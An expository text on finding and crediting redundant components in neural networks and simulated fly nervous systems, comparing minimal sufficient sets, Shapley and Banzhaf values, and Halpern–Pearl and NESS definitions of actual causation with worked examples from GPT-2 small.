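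The team tested it on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They measured how much removing the circuit reduced performance on the task, how well the circuit performed the task by itself, and how much more its removal reduced performance on that task than on other tasks on average. Each score is averaged over circuit sizes, with extra weight for small circuits, and has a maximum of 1.

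| Method | Stopping the task | Faithfulness | Stopping only this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner improves on patching single heads by at most 0.01. The tuned version does better, but the team chose its settings for each task using the same scores that the table reports, which favours it. Comparisons between versions of JuntaLearner give better evidence that sets matter. In all three models, training that began with large sets did better on all three measures than training on single heads throughout.

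Witnesses helped less than the name-mover result might suggest. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it raised the score for stopping only the intended task but lowered the other two. This may be because the final tests let the rest of the model respond to a removal, so backups matter for stopping the task even if they contribute little to the undisturbed run.

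JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is its speed in Llama, the largest model. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task there, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head, because the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. In the two smaller models it was slower than patching. JuntaLearner also doesn't list the minimal sets. If two heads took the first two places in its ranking, the ranking alone wouldn't show whether they were both indispensable or were related like A and B.

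### Sufficient sets in simulated nervous systems

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched for sufficient sets in simulations of the fly nervous system. As in language models, the problem is to find a few important units among thousands. In one simulation, a pulse of current into a single neuron makes 144 motor neurons produce a walking rhythm. Earlier researchers had reduced this simulation from 4,604 neurons to 148: the stimulated neuron, the motor neurons and three others (277, 617 and 1167).

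The team tested this circuit and several variants with 32 random draws of the simulation's parameters that they had not used in the search. Loss of rhythm ranges from 0 to 1.

| Neurons kept besides the stimulated and motor neurons | Average loss of rhythm | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.912 | 32 of 32 |
| any two of 277, 617 and 1167 | 0.912 | 32 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 1167 | 0.017 | 0 of 32 |
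| 277, 617, 86 | 0.078 | 1 of 32 |
| 277, 617, 1167, 86 | 0.0004 | 0 of 32 |

If the analyst accepts an average loss of up to 0.10, neurons 1167 and 86 are alternatives, and the results fit 277 AND 617 AND (1167 OR 86), a version of the three-feature example. If the limit is 0.05, neuron 86 can't adequately replace 1167, and the published circuit is the only set of its size found to pass. Whether a system contains redundancy therefore depends partly on how much loss the analyst accepts.

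Mahdavi and colleagues describe the three published neurons as individually necessary, but only for removals from the 148-neuron circuit. This restriction matters because every member of a minimal sufficient set is, by definition, necessary within that set. In the two-feature example, A is necessary within {A} but not in the whole system. One of the team's searches in fact ended with a set of 319 neurons that omitted 1167 and lost only 0.03 of the rhythm, although this was in a less precise simulation.

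The search removes a large group of neurons at once. If the rhythm survives, it discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group and tests the parts. When two parts can each be removed alone, it also checks whether they can be removed together. In five of seven runs with different random seeds, the search got down to 148 neurons, using 66 to 97 tests, and three of those five runs found exactly the published circuit. The other two runs stopped at 319 and 4,046 neurons.

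The check on joint removal also detects redundancy. In small artificial systems with a redundant pair, 73 per cent of these checks failed, because each part contained one of the duplicates. None failed in systems with only additive effects or with a pair of jointly necessary neurons.

Mahdavi and colleagues call the sets that pass their final tests certified, but the evidence is statistical and not a proof. With no failures in 32 runs, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 9.1 per cent. The 0.05 limit applies to the average loss rather than to each run, and the published circuit lost 0.332 in its worst run. A bound that assumed nothing about how the losses are distributed would be too loose to show that any of the sets they tested meets the 0.05 limit.

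Searching also helps more in some systems than in others. In a simulation of a fly's entire central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, the team's other search method removed 62,844 neurons with a loss of 0.007, while removing the same number at random caused an average loss of 0.727. In a smaller model of the nerve cord, without inhibitory neurons, searching did no better than chance. Removing 276 selected neurons caused a loss of 0.490, compared with 0.502 for 276 random ones. The damage there seems to depend almost entirely on the number of neurons removed, so a list of minimal sets would be very long and would reveal little about any particular neuron.

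## How Shapley values divide credit among duplicate features

When a behaviour has thousands of minimal sets, an analyst may prefer a single number for each feature. The best-known such number is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. It is calculated from every set of features, so duplicates don't score zero as they do under single ablations. But the duplicates split the credit, so each one's share shrinks as their number grows.

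### The coalition function and the formula

The calculation starts from a coalition function, v. For each set of features S, v(S) is the strength of the behaviour when the analyst ablates every feature outside S and lets the features in S respond. In the two-feature example, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for {A}, {B} and {A, B}.

Suppose that the analyst ablates all n features, then restores them one at a time and credits each with the change in v when it comes back. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all n! orders:

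φ(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of features that the analyst restores before i. Since many orders share the same P, we can also sum over sets:

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the two-feature example, A gets 1 if it comes back first and 0 if it comes back second. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and so is B's.

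Most work on Shapley values in machine learning concerns a model's inputs. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) was an early application to internal units, and scored the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Calculating exact values would require v for every set of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling and developed a faster algorithm for finding the highest-scoring filters. The removal test shows that the 30 filters matter jointly, but not that filters with low values are unimportant, since duplicates can have very low values.

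### Why k duplicates get 1/k each

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, set out in roughly this form:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features get equal credit if adding either one to any set that contains neither has the same effect.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets no credit.
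- Additivity: if v is the sum of two coalition functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

Efficiency and symmetry alone determine the result for an OR gate. Suppose any one of k duplicates is enough to produce the behaviour, so v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The duplicates are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same credit, c. By efficiency, the credits sum to the total effect, so kc = 1 − 0 and c = 1/k. Any rule that gives a duplicate more than 1/k must either treat interchangeable features differently or assign more credit in total than the total effect.

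An AND gate with two inputs gives the same numbers. Its v is 1 for {A, B} and 0 for every smaller set, so whichever feature is restored second gets the credit, and each averages 1/2. An analyst who sees only the two shares can't tell whether A and B are duplicates or are both needed, even though removing A stops the output only if both are needed. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) cite a more general result of this kind in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Scoring methods that satisfy versions of efficiency and additivity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model's output would respond to local changes.

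### The three-feature example

The output of N AND (A OR B) turns on once the analyst restores N and at least one of the duplicates. The table shows which feature completes that combination in each of the six orders.

| Order of restoring | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| N, A, B | A |
| N, B, A | B |
| A, N, B | N |
| A, B, N | N |
| B, N, A | N |
| B, A, N | N |

N gets 4/6, or 2/3, while A and B get 1/6 each. With k duplicates instead of two, N completes the combination unless it comes back first, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, so N gets k/(k + 1). The duplicates divide the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

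| Number of duplicates | N | Each duplicate | All duplicates together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

Copying a feature thus lowers the group's total credit and raises N's, although the behaviour depends on the group as much as on N. In the plain OR gate, by contrast, the group's total stays at 1.

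Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive this shift for any two-input model that gains an exact copy of one input. Before the copy is added, the other input's credit is the average of its effect alone and its effect alongside its partner. The copy changes the weights from 1/2 each to 1/3 for the effect alone and 2/3 for the effect alongside the partner. N has no effect alone and an effect of 1 alongside A, so its credit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness auditors could therefore get different figures for effectively the same model, depending on whether they count the copy as a separate feature.

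The shrinking shares are a particular problem for analysts who use a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, an analyst would discard every duplicate in N's partner group once there were five, and every duplicate in a plain OR gate once there were 21. A lower cut-off would have the same effect with more duplicates. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), a paper on testing neural networks, describes a method that selects neurons whose Shapley value exceeds a set threshold.

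Arora and colleagues rank components instead of assigning them shares of credit. They train the ranking so that keeping only the top few components preserves the behaviour as well as possible, however many are kept. In the three-feature example, an ideal ranking would put N and one duplicate in the top two places no matter how many copies existed. The remaining copies could appear anywhere below them, because restoring them adds nothing. Extra copies therefore don't dilute the importance of the top-ranked duplicate, but an analyst can't reliably detect them from the ranking.

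### Why the backup gets as much credit as the active cause

The table compares the coalition functions of the two-feature and backup examples.

| Features left intact | v, two-feature example | v, backup example |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1, because ablating A turns B on |
| A and B | 1 | 1, with B idle |

The two columns are identical, so the Shapley values are too. A and B get 1/2 each, although A produced the output and B did nothing. Any measure calculated from v alone has the same problem, however accurately v is estimated, because v is symmetric in A and B and contains no information about which feature was active in the undisturbed run. The measure must either credit them equally or choose between them arbitrarily.

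We can roughly check this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using Gong and colleagues' measurements. We treat the three name movers as one player and the eight backups as another, and leave the rest of the model intact. Removing the name movers lowers the score difference by 0.28, removing the backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing both lowers it by 1.30. The name movers' Shapley value is the average of 0.28 and 1.00 (1.30 − 0.30), which is 0.64. The backups' value is the average of 0.30 and 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28), which is 0.66. The backups therefore get slightly more credit, although the name movers contribute more than four times as much directly in the undisturbed run.

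One remedy is to redefine v by holding the features in S at their values from the undisturbed run instead of letting them respond. B's recorded value is 0 in the backup example, so v({B}) becomes 0 and A gets all the credit, but B's credit no longer reflects its ability to take over. In the two-feature example, both recorded values are 1 and the shares stay at 1/2. The formula and the axioms are the same for both versions of v, so an analyst can't use them to choose between the versions.

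### Are equal shares fair?

In the two-feature example, equal shares seem hard to improve on, because nothing in the equations distinguishes A from B and any other split would be arbitrary. The shares also sum to the full effect of 1, so an analyst who knows which features are duplicates can recover that effect by adding their shares, whereas adding their single-ablation effects gives 0. Frye and colleagues want to drop the symmetry axiom, but even they call it a reasonable initial expectation.

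The Shapley value also distinguishes redundant features from idle ones in on-off systems without inhibition. If a feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set, restoring the set's other members first and then that feature switches the output on, so the feature gets positive credit in at least one order. A feature that belongs to no such set never switches the output on and gets 0.

Kumar and colleagues object to the averaging itself. A's share of 1/6 in the three-feature example is the average of five zeros and a one, and no experiment on A changes the output by 1/6. They argue that people explain things by choosing particular contrasts, not by averaging over all the possible ones. Their illustration, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, has the same structure as the three-feature example. A beetle's wings grow unusually long when it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations.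 To explain how it differs from beetles with normal wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. The Shapley value also ranks the temperature first, with 2/3 against 1/6 for each mutation, but Kumar and colleagues object to splitting the outcome additively among the three at all.

They also question additivity. Without it, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to null players and divides the total equally among the rest. In the three-feature example, that rule would give N, A and B 1/3 each. N's larger share therefore depends on additivity, while the 1/k result for an OR gate does not. Additivity is useful in practice because it guarantees that a feature's credit for the average behaviour over many prompts equals the average of its credits on each prompt. But this convenience is a weak reason to believe that N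 is exactly four times as important as A.

Another of their criticisms concerns the states in which analysts measure v. In the two-feature example, the equal shares depend on two states that occur only under intervention. A model's behaviour in such states may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs. The alternative is to estimate v({A}) by averaging the output over all ordinary inputs on which A has its observed value. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can credit features with no influence on the output. Suppose that half the inputs are clean and that the output depends only on A, while B copies the input but has no connection to the output. B still predicts the output perfectly, so A and B get 1/4 each, as they would if the output were A OR B. For someone trying to find duplicates, this method seems worse than testing unusual states.

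### Credit for features that play no part

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use formal logic to criticise the Shapley value. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features while giving none to relevant ones.

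One classifier returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. On the input (1, 0, 1), it returns x₂, which is 0, and x₃ has no effect. Each set of features is assigned the average output when those features keep their actual values and the others vary at random. The resulting Shapley values are −1/4 for x₁, −3/8 for x₂ and 1/8 for x₃. The credit for x₃ comes entirely from cases in which x₁ is free to be 0, although x₁ is 1 in this input.

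A sequel, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that Boolean functions with any number of variables can have Shapley values that give an irrelevant feature more importance than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because some sets of features should not count towards a feature's importance, whereas in a game every coalition is acceptable.

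These results don't apply to the worked examples, where there is no inhibition and every relevant feature gets positive credit. They do apply to the earlier system in which I suppresses A's effect and B blocks I, Y = A AND (B OR NOT I). With all three features on, A and B together guarantee the output whatever I does, so I is logically irrelevant. Yet restoring I after A but before B turns the output off, which gives I a Shapley value of −1/6. That value can mislead an analyst who wants the conditions that guarantee this output, but it is relevant to one who wants to know what each feature can do to the output. Huang and Marques-Silva's blanket conclusion that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation holds only for the first purpose.

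Their later paper, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025), suggests that the coalition function was the problem, more than the averaging. It keeps the Shapley formula but bases v(S) on how many output-changing alterations of the input become impossible when the features in S are fixed, considering only alterations to minimal sets of features. In the on-off examples, those sets are the minimal cut sets, and v(S) is the proportion of them that have a member in S. The three-feature example has the cut sets {N} and {A, B}, so N gets 1/2 and A and B get 1/4 each. With k duplicates, N still gets 1/2 and the duplicates split the other half, so copying no longer shifts credit to N. Each duplicate's share still falls, to 1/(2k), so a fixed cut-off would still discard them all once k is large enough.

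### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which like the Shapley value originated in the study of voting power and games, gives every set of other features the same weight:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × sum over all sets S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the average effect of restoring i when each of the other features is intact with probability 1/2. A and B again get 1/2 each in the two-feature example. In the three-feature example, N changes the output for three of the four sets of other features, while A does so only for {N}. N therefore gets 3/4 and the duplicates get 1/4 each, a total of 5/4.

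The Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency, so the 1/k proof doesn't apply to it, and it can give duplicates even less credit than the Shapley value does. In an OR gate with k duplicates, each one changes the output only if all the others are missing, so each gets 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With ten duplicates, each gets about 0.002, compared with 0.1 under the Shapley value, and the whole group gets only about 0.02. As the number of duplicates grows, each one's Banzhaf value approaches zero, which is the value single ablations give.

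### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues replace the equal weighting of orders with any weighting w that adds up to 1:

φ_w(i) = sum over all orders of w(order) × [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Asymmetric Shapley values keep every axiom except symmetry. If one feature is known to influence another, the analyst can allow only orders in which the influencing feature comes first, or only those in which it comes last. Frye and colleagues mainly put it first. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and required age, sex, native country and race to precede features such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features.

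In the backup example, B depends on A. If A must come first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. The two-feature example has no arrow between A and B, so both orders are allowed and the shares stay at 1/2. Asymmetric values can therefore distinguish the two systems, because the analyst supplies information about the wiring that v does not contain.

| Measure | Two-feature: A, B | Three-feature: N, A, B | Backup: A, B |
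|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Asymmetric, influences first | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 0 |

In GPT-2 small, putting the name mover heads first would give them a credit of 1.00 and the backup heads 0.30. This split is much closer to what happens in the undisturbed run than the Shapley values of 0.64 and 0.66.

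Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that these values are sensitive to prior causal knowledge. Software such as *shapr* (2025) requires the user to specify at least a partial causal order. This is easier inside a network, where the order of the layers rules out many influences. But the direction of the ordering needs care when v comes from ablations. In a chain where A switches on M and M switches on the output, neither works without the other, so whichever is restored last gets all the credit. Restoring causes before their effects therefore gives M all the credit and A none. This rule picks out the active cause in the backup example, but in an ordinary chain it would hide the component that starts the chain.

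### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single number can't describe how features work together. They look at the change a feature makes when added to each possible set of other features, and report three quantities:

- The unique part, U, is the smallest of these changes.
- The redundant part, R, is the change when every other feature is ablated, minus U.
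- The synergistic part, S, is the largest change minus the change when every other feature is ablated.

In the two-feature example, a duplicate adds 1 to the empty set and 0 when the other duplicate is present, so it has U = 0, R = 1 and S = 0. An input to an AND gate adds 0 to the empty set and 1 when the other input is present, so it has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. R and S therefore distinguish duplicates from AND inputs, which Shapley values cannot do here because both receive the same share.

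However, it fails on the three-feature example. N, A and B all add 0 to the empty set and 1 in their most favourable setting, so all three have U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. A and B are duplicates, but their redundancy appears only when N is present, and R measures redundancy relative to a state without N.

Aghilar and colleagues also define a measure for pairs, which handles this case. For features i and j and any set C of other features, they calculate:

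v(C ∪ {i, j}) + v(C) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j})

The largest positive result over all sets C is the pair's synergy, and the absolute value of the most negative result is its redundancy. For A and B with N present, the result is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, a redundancy of 1. For N and A with B absent, it is 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, a synergy of 1. All of these quantities are computed from v alone, so they are the same for A and B in the backup example as for simultaneous causes.

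The team applied both measures to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They first used ten heads, testing all 1,024 subsets, and then used 26. The table shows averages for some of the pairs. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name is repeated, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from that name.

| Pair of heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
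|---|---|---|---|---|
| two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The clearest result is that induction and S-inhibition heads depend on each other, as expected of successive steps in a circuit. The evidence for redundancy is less consistent. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs with the same role as mainly redundant, but in the ten-head analysis those pairs show more synergy than redundancy, and with 26 heads the difference is slight. The larger analysis also seems incomplete. It includes the same four S-inhibition heads, and adding heads cannot lower a maximum over all sets if the prompts stay the same. But the synergy of those four heads fell from 0.200 to 0.148, so the team probably tested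 only some of the 67 million possible sets or used different prompts.

They also report that three heads have almost no measured effect under ordinary patching but contribute substantially in combination. Their ordinary patching measures the effect of restoring one head while all the other heads under study are ablated. Removing one head from the intact model is a different experiment. In the two-feature example, the effect is 1 for restoring one feature and 0 for removing one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary ablation would miss these heads.

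The measure for single heads doesn't pick out the backups. The six heads that Aghilar and colleagues label as backup name movers have R values between 0.02 and 0.19, among the lower ones in the 26-head analysis. The three-feature example suggests why. With every other head under study ablated, the backups lack the signal that determines which name they copy, and restoring any one of them slightly lowers the score for the right answer. They can replace the name movers only when that signal is present.

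The two negative name movers have the highest R values, 3.07 and 2.70. Each raises the score difference by more than 1 when restored alone, but lowers it by 1.5 or more in its least favourable setting. R is the gap between these two effects, so a head can have a large R because it lowers the score difference in some settings, even if no other head can replace it.

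## Definitions of actual causation applied to redundant features

Minimal sets and Shapley values describe what each feature could do, so they can't show that A produced the output in the backup example while B was inactive. Theories of actual causation address what caused a particular effect on a particular occasion. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, with claims about particular events, such as that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year. In a neural network, the occasion is one run on one prompt.

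Definitions of actual causation follow two main traditions. One defines a cause as a member of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. The other keeps the but-for test and applies it under changed circumstances.

### INUS conditions and the NESS test

The philosopher J. L. Mackie took the first approach in 1965, proposing that a cause is typically an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Suppose a short circuit sets a house on fire. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. All three together were sufficient, and the short circuit was a necessary part of that combination because the other two would not have started the fire without it. The combination was unnecessary, since the house could have caught fire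 in some other way.

In the three-feature example, A is an INUS condition. It can't produce the output alone, but it is an indispensable part of {N, A}, which can. {N, A} is unnecessary because {N, B} also produces the output. In the two-feature example, A is sufficient, so it isn't strictly an INUS condition. Mackie covered such cases by requiring only that a cause be "at least" an INUS condition.

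Lawyers needed a similar idea because courts have to assign liability when two causes coincide. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 1927, a locomotive started a fire that merged with a second fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have burned it. By the but-for test, neither fire caused the damage, but the court held the railway liable.

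The legal scholar Richard Wright dealt with such cases in 1985 by developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré into the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2008) states it in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, an event A is a cause of an effect if A belongs to some set of events that all actually occurred, and that set is sufficient for the effect but would not be sufficient without A.

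| System | Candidate | Sufficient set | What remains without the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | A | {A} | nothing |
| Two-feature | B | {B} | nothing |
| Three-feature | N | {N, A} | {A}, insufficient |
| Three-feature | A | {N, A} | {N}, insufficient |
| Three-feature | B | {N, B} | {N}, insufficient |

Every feature in the two systems passes the test, as both fires would in the Kingston case. A feature only has to be necessary within its own sufficient set, so it can pass even if another sufficient set exists. An idle feature would fail, since removing it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In these systems, the features that pass are exactly the members of the minimal sufficient sets.

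### Why preemption requires a causal notion of sufficiency

The NESS test is harder to apply when one cause preempts another. In an example of Wright's, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. The shot caused the death, but the poisoning also passes the test, because the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for the death and the drinking alone does not.

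Wright answered that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters, but doubts that adding this condition to the sufficient set helps, because the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not she is alive at that point. It is also unclear how many background conditions a sufficient set should include, such as that Victoria wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

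In the backup example, B is off, so nothing in it corresponds to the poisoning. We can add a counterpart by giving the backup its own trigger, T, which is on in the clean run:

A = X, B = T AND NOT A, Y = A OR B

In the story of Suzy and Billy, T is Billy's throw and B is still his rock striking the bottle. T guarantees the output, because A produces it if A is on, and if A is off, T switches on B, which produces it instead. The plain NESS test therefore counts T as a cause, even though A blocked the path from T to the output.

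Halpern's solution strengthens the notion of sufficiency. A set is strongly sufficient if it still guarantees the effect when the analyst holds any other variables at the values they had in the actual run. B was 0 in that run, and with B held at 0, A still guarantees the output but T does not, so only A is strongly sufficient. Applying this definition requires a causal model, because every state that the equations allow satisfies "if T, then Y". The analyst can exclude T only by knowing that it acts through B and that B was off.

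Strong sufficiency may also be too strict because it requires the set to guarantee the effect in every context. Halpern imagines an election that bad weather would cancel. No set of votes guarantees a winner whatever the weather, so no vote counts as a cause of the result, even on a fine day. He therefore also defines a version that covers only a chosen range of contexts. Anyone analysing a language model has to choose a range too, since hardly any set of features guarantees an answer on every possible prompt.

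### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the but-for test instead. They published a definition in 2001 and an updated version in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Each version has three conditions for a set of features to be a cause:

1. The features had the values in question, and the effect occurred.
2. Changing those values stops the effect, under circumstances that the definition specifies.
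3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The versions differ only in the second condition. In the 2005 version, the analyst divides the variables into two groups, Z, which includes the candidate cause, and W. The condition then has two parts:

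- Part (a): for some setting of W, which may differ from the actual one, changing the candidate stops the effect.
- Part (b): with the candidate at its actual value, the effect still occurs when the analyst applies all or only some of that setting of W, and also when the analyst holds any of the variables in Z at their actual values.

Part (a) reveals a dependence that other causes were hiding. Part (b) prevents the analyst from inventing a dependence by imagining a different situation. It covers partial settings of W because of an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of death, because the analyst can imagine that the second man fired and the third did not. Under the 2005 version, loading the gun is not a cause, because the prisoner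 survives if the analyst makes only one of these changes, stopping the third man from shooting.

The 2015 version shortens the second condition. It requires a set of variables W such that changing the candidate while holding W at its actual values stops the effect. Part (b) is then automatically true, because setting variables to values they already have changes nothing. W can be empty, which gives the ordinary but-for test, so all three versions accept every but-for cause.

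### The verdicts on the three examples

To test A in the two-feature example under the 2005 version, we put B in W and set it to 0. Removing A now stops the output, which satisfies part (a). With A on, the output occurs whether B is 0 or 1, which satisfies part (b). A is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B. The pair {A, B} is not a cause, because either feature alone already qualifies.

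Under the 2015 version, we can't hold B at 0 when testing A, because B was actually 1. Removing A leaves the output on whether or not we hold B fixed, so A alone isn't a cause, and neither is B. Removing both stops the output, so {A, B} is the cause. Halpern calls A and B parts of a cause, and thinks that when people talk about causes, they often mean such parts. Whether duplicates are one joint cause or two separate ones remains disputed.

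In the three-feature example, N is a but-for cause, so it is a cause under both versions. A and B are each causes under the 2005 version, by the earlier argument with N left on. Under the 2015 version, the other cause is the set {A, B}.

In the backup example, B was 0, so even under the 2015 version we may hold it at 0. Removing A then stops the output, so A is a cause. B = 1 can't be a cause because it never happened. If we include the trigger T, it isn't a cause under the 2015 version, because A keeps the output on when we remove T. T isn't a cause under the 2005 version either. We could set A to 0 so that the output depends on T, but part (b) would then require the output to stay on with T on, A at 0 and B at its actual value of 0, and the output turns off in that case.

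| System | But-for test | NESS, strong sufficiency | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | none | A; B | A; B | {A, B} |
| Three-feature | N | N; A; B | N; A; B | N; {A, B} |
| Backup, with or without T | none | A | A | A |

In the last row, both versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition clearly improve on minimal sets and Shapley values because they distinguish the backup example from the two-feature example. The 2015 version also distinguishes duplicates from joint causes. If both A and B were needed, as in an AND gate, each would be a cause by itself. Under the 2005 version, A and B are separate causes in both cases, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which kind of gate produced it.

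### Running the test on a network

Holding a variable at its actual value is easy in a neural network because it is a form of activation patching. The researcher ablates the candidate in a run on the clean prompt and sets the components in W to their values from the unablated run. If W is empty, this procedure measures the candidate's total effect. If W contains every other component, the procedure measures the direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues defined it for Chinchilla 7B. In the backup example, A has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1, so only the direct effect identifies A as the cause.

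But the direct effect isn't always the right measurement, because freezing M hides A's effect if A acts on the output only through M. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the analyst therefore looks for some set W that reveals the dependence. The witnesses that Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over come from this idea.

As a rough illustration, we apply the 2015 version to the three name movers in GPT-2 small, treating Gong and colleagues' averages as if they came from a single run. We define the effect as "Mary" outscoring "John" by at least 1 point. In the intact model, the margin is 2.57 points.

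| Components held at their original outputs | Score difference without the name movers | Does the effect still occur? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.29 | yes |
| the 8 backups | 1.72 | yes |
| everything else | 0.05 | no |

The name movers meet the second condition, but only if we also freeze components outside the known backups. They fail the third condition. Together they contribute 2.52 points, so the two largest contributors must supply at least 1.68. Removing those two with everything else frozen leaves at most 0.89 points. The minimal cause therefore contains at most two name movers, and perhaps only one.

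### Why the two traditions agree on which features are involved

In systems like the two- and three-feature examples, every feature is on, no feature affects another and nothing inhibits the output. Freezing a feature makes no difference in these systems, because removing another feature wouldn't change it. The causes under the 2015 version are therefore exactly the minimal cut sets. The causes under the 2005 version are the features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, which are also the features that pass the NESS test.

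The features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set are always the same as those that belong to at least one minimal cut set. Suppose A belongs to a minimal sufficient set S. If the analyst removes A and everything outside S, only S without A remains, which is insufficient, so the output stops. The removed features therefore include a minimal cut set. That cut set must contain A, because otherwise removing it would leave all of S intact and the output would continue.

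The reverse argument is similar. Suppose that A belongs to a minimal cut set K. Because K is minimal, the output continues if the analyst removes every member of K except A. The remaining features therefore include a minimal sufficient set. That set must contain A, because otherwise it would remain intact after the removal of all of K, and the output would continue.

Theorists who start from sufficiency and those who start from the but-for test will therefore agree that N, A and B are all involved in the three-feature example and that an idle feature is not, but they can disagree about how to group the features. Part of this result holds for causal models in general. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version of his definition is a cause under the 2005 version, though the converse can fail in more complicated systems.

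The agreement fails under inhibition if the analyst tests sufficiency by isolating features. In the earlier system Y = A AND (B OR NOT I), B is a but-for cause but belongs to no minimal sufficient set found this way. The NESS test gives the better answer because it requires a set of facts that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Only A and B together guarantee it, so both pass the test.

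### Removing the information that the effect occurred

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, propose a test that doesn't involve removing the cause. They discard information about the actual run until the remaining record leaves open whether the effect occurred. They then add the candidate cause and check whether the effect must follow. A candidate is a cause if it meets three conditions:

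1. The candidate and the effect both occurred.
2. For some partial record that leaves the effect open, setting the candidate to its actual value guarantees the effect. This must remain true when the analyst also sets any other variables to their actual values.
3. For no partial record that omits the candidate and leaves the effect open would the candidate's opposite also guarantee the effect.

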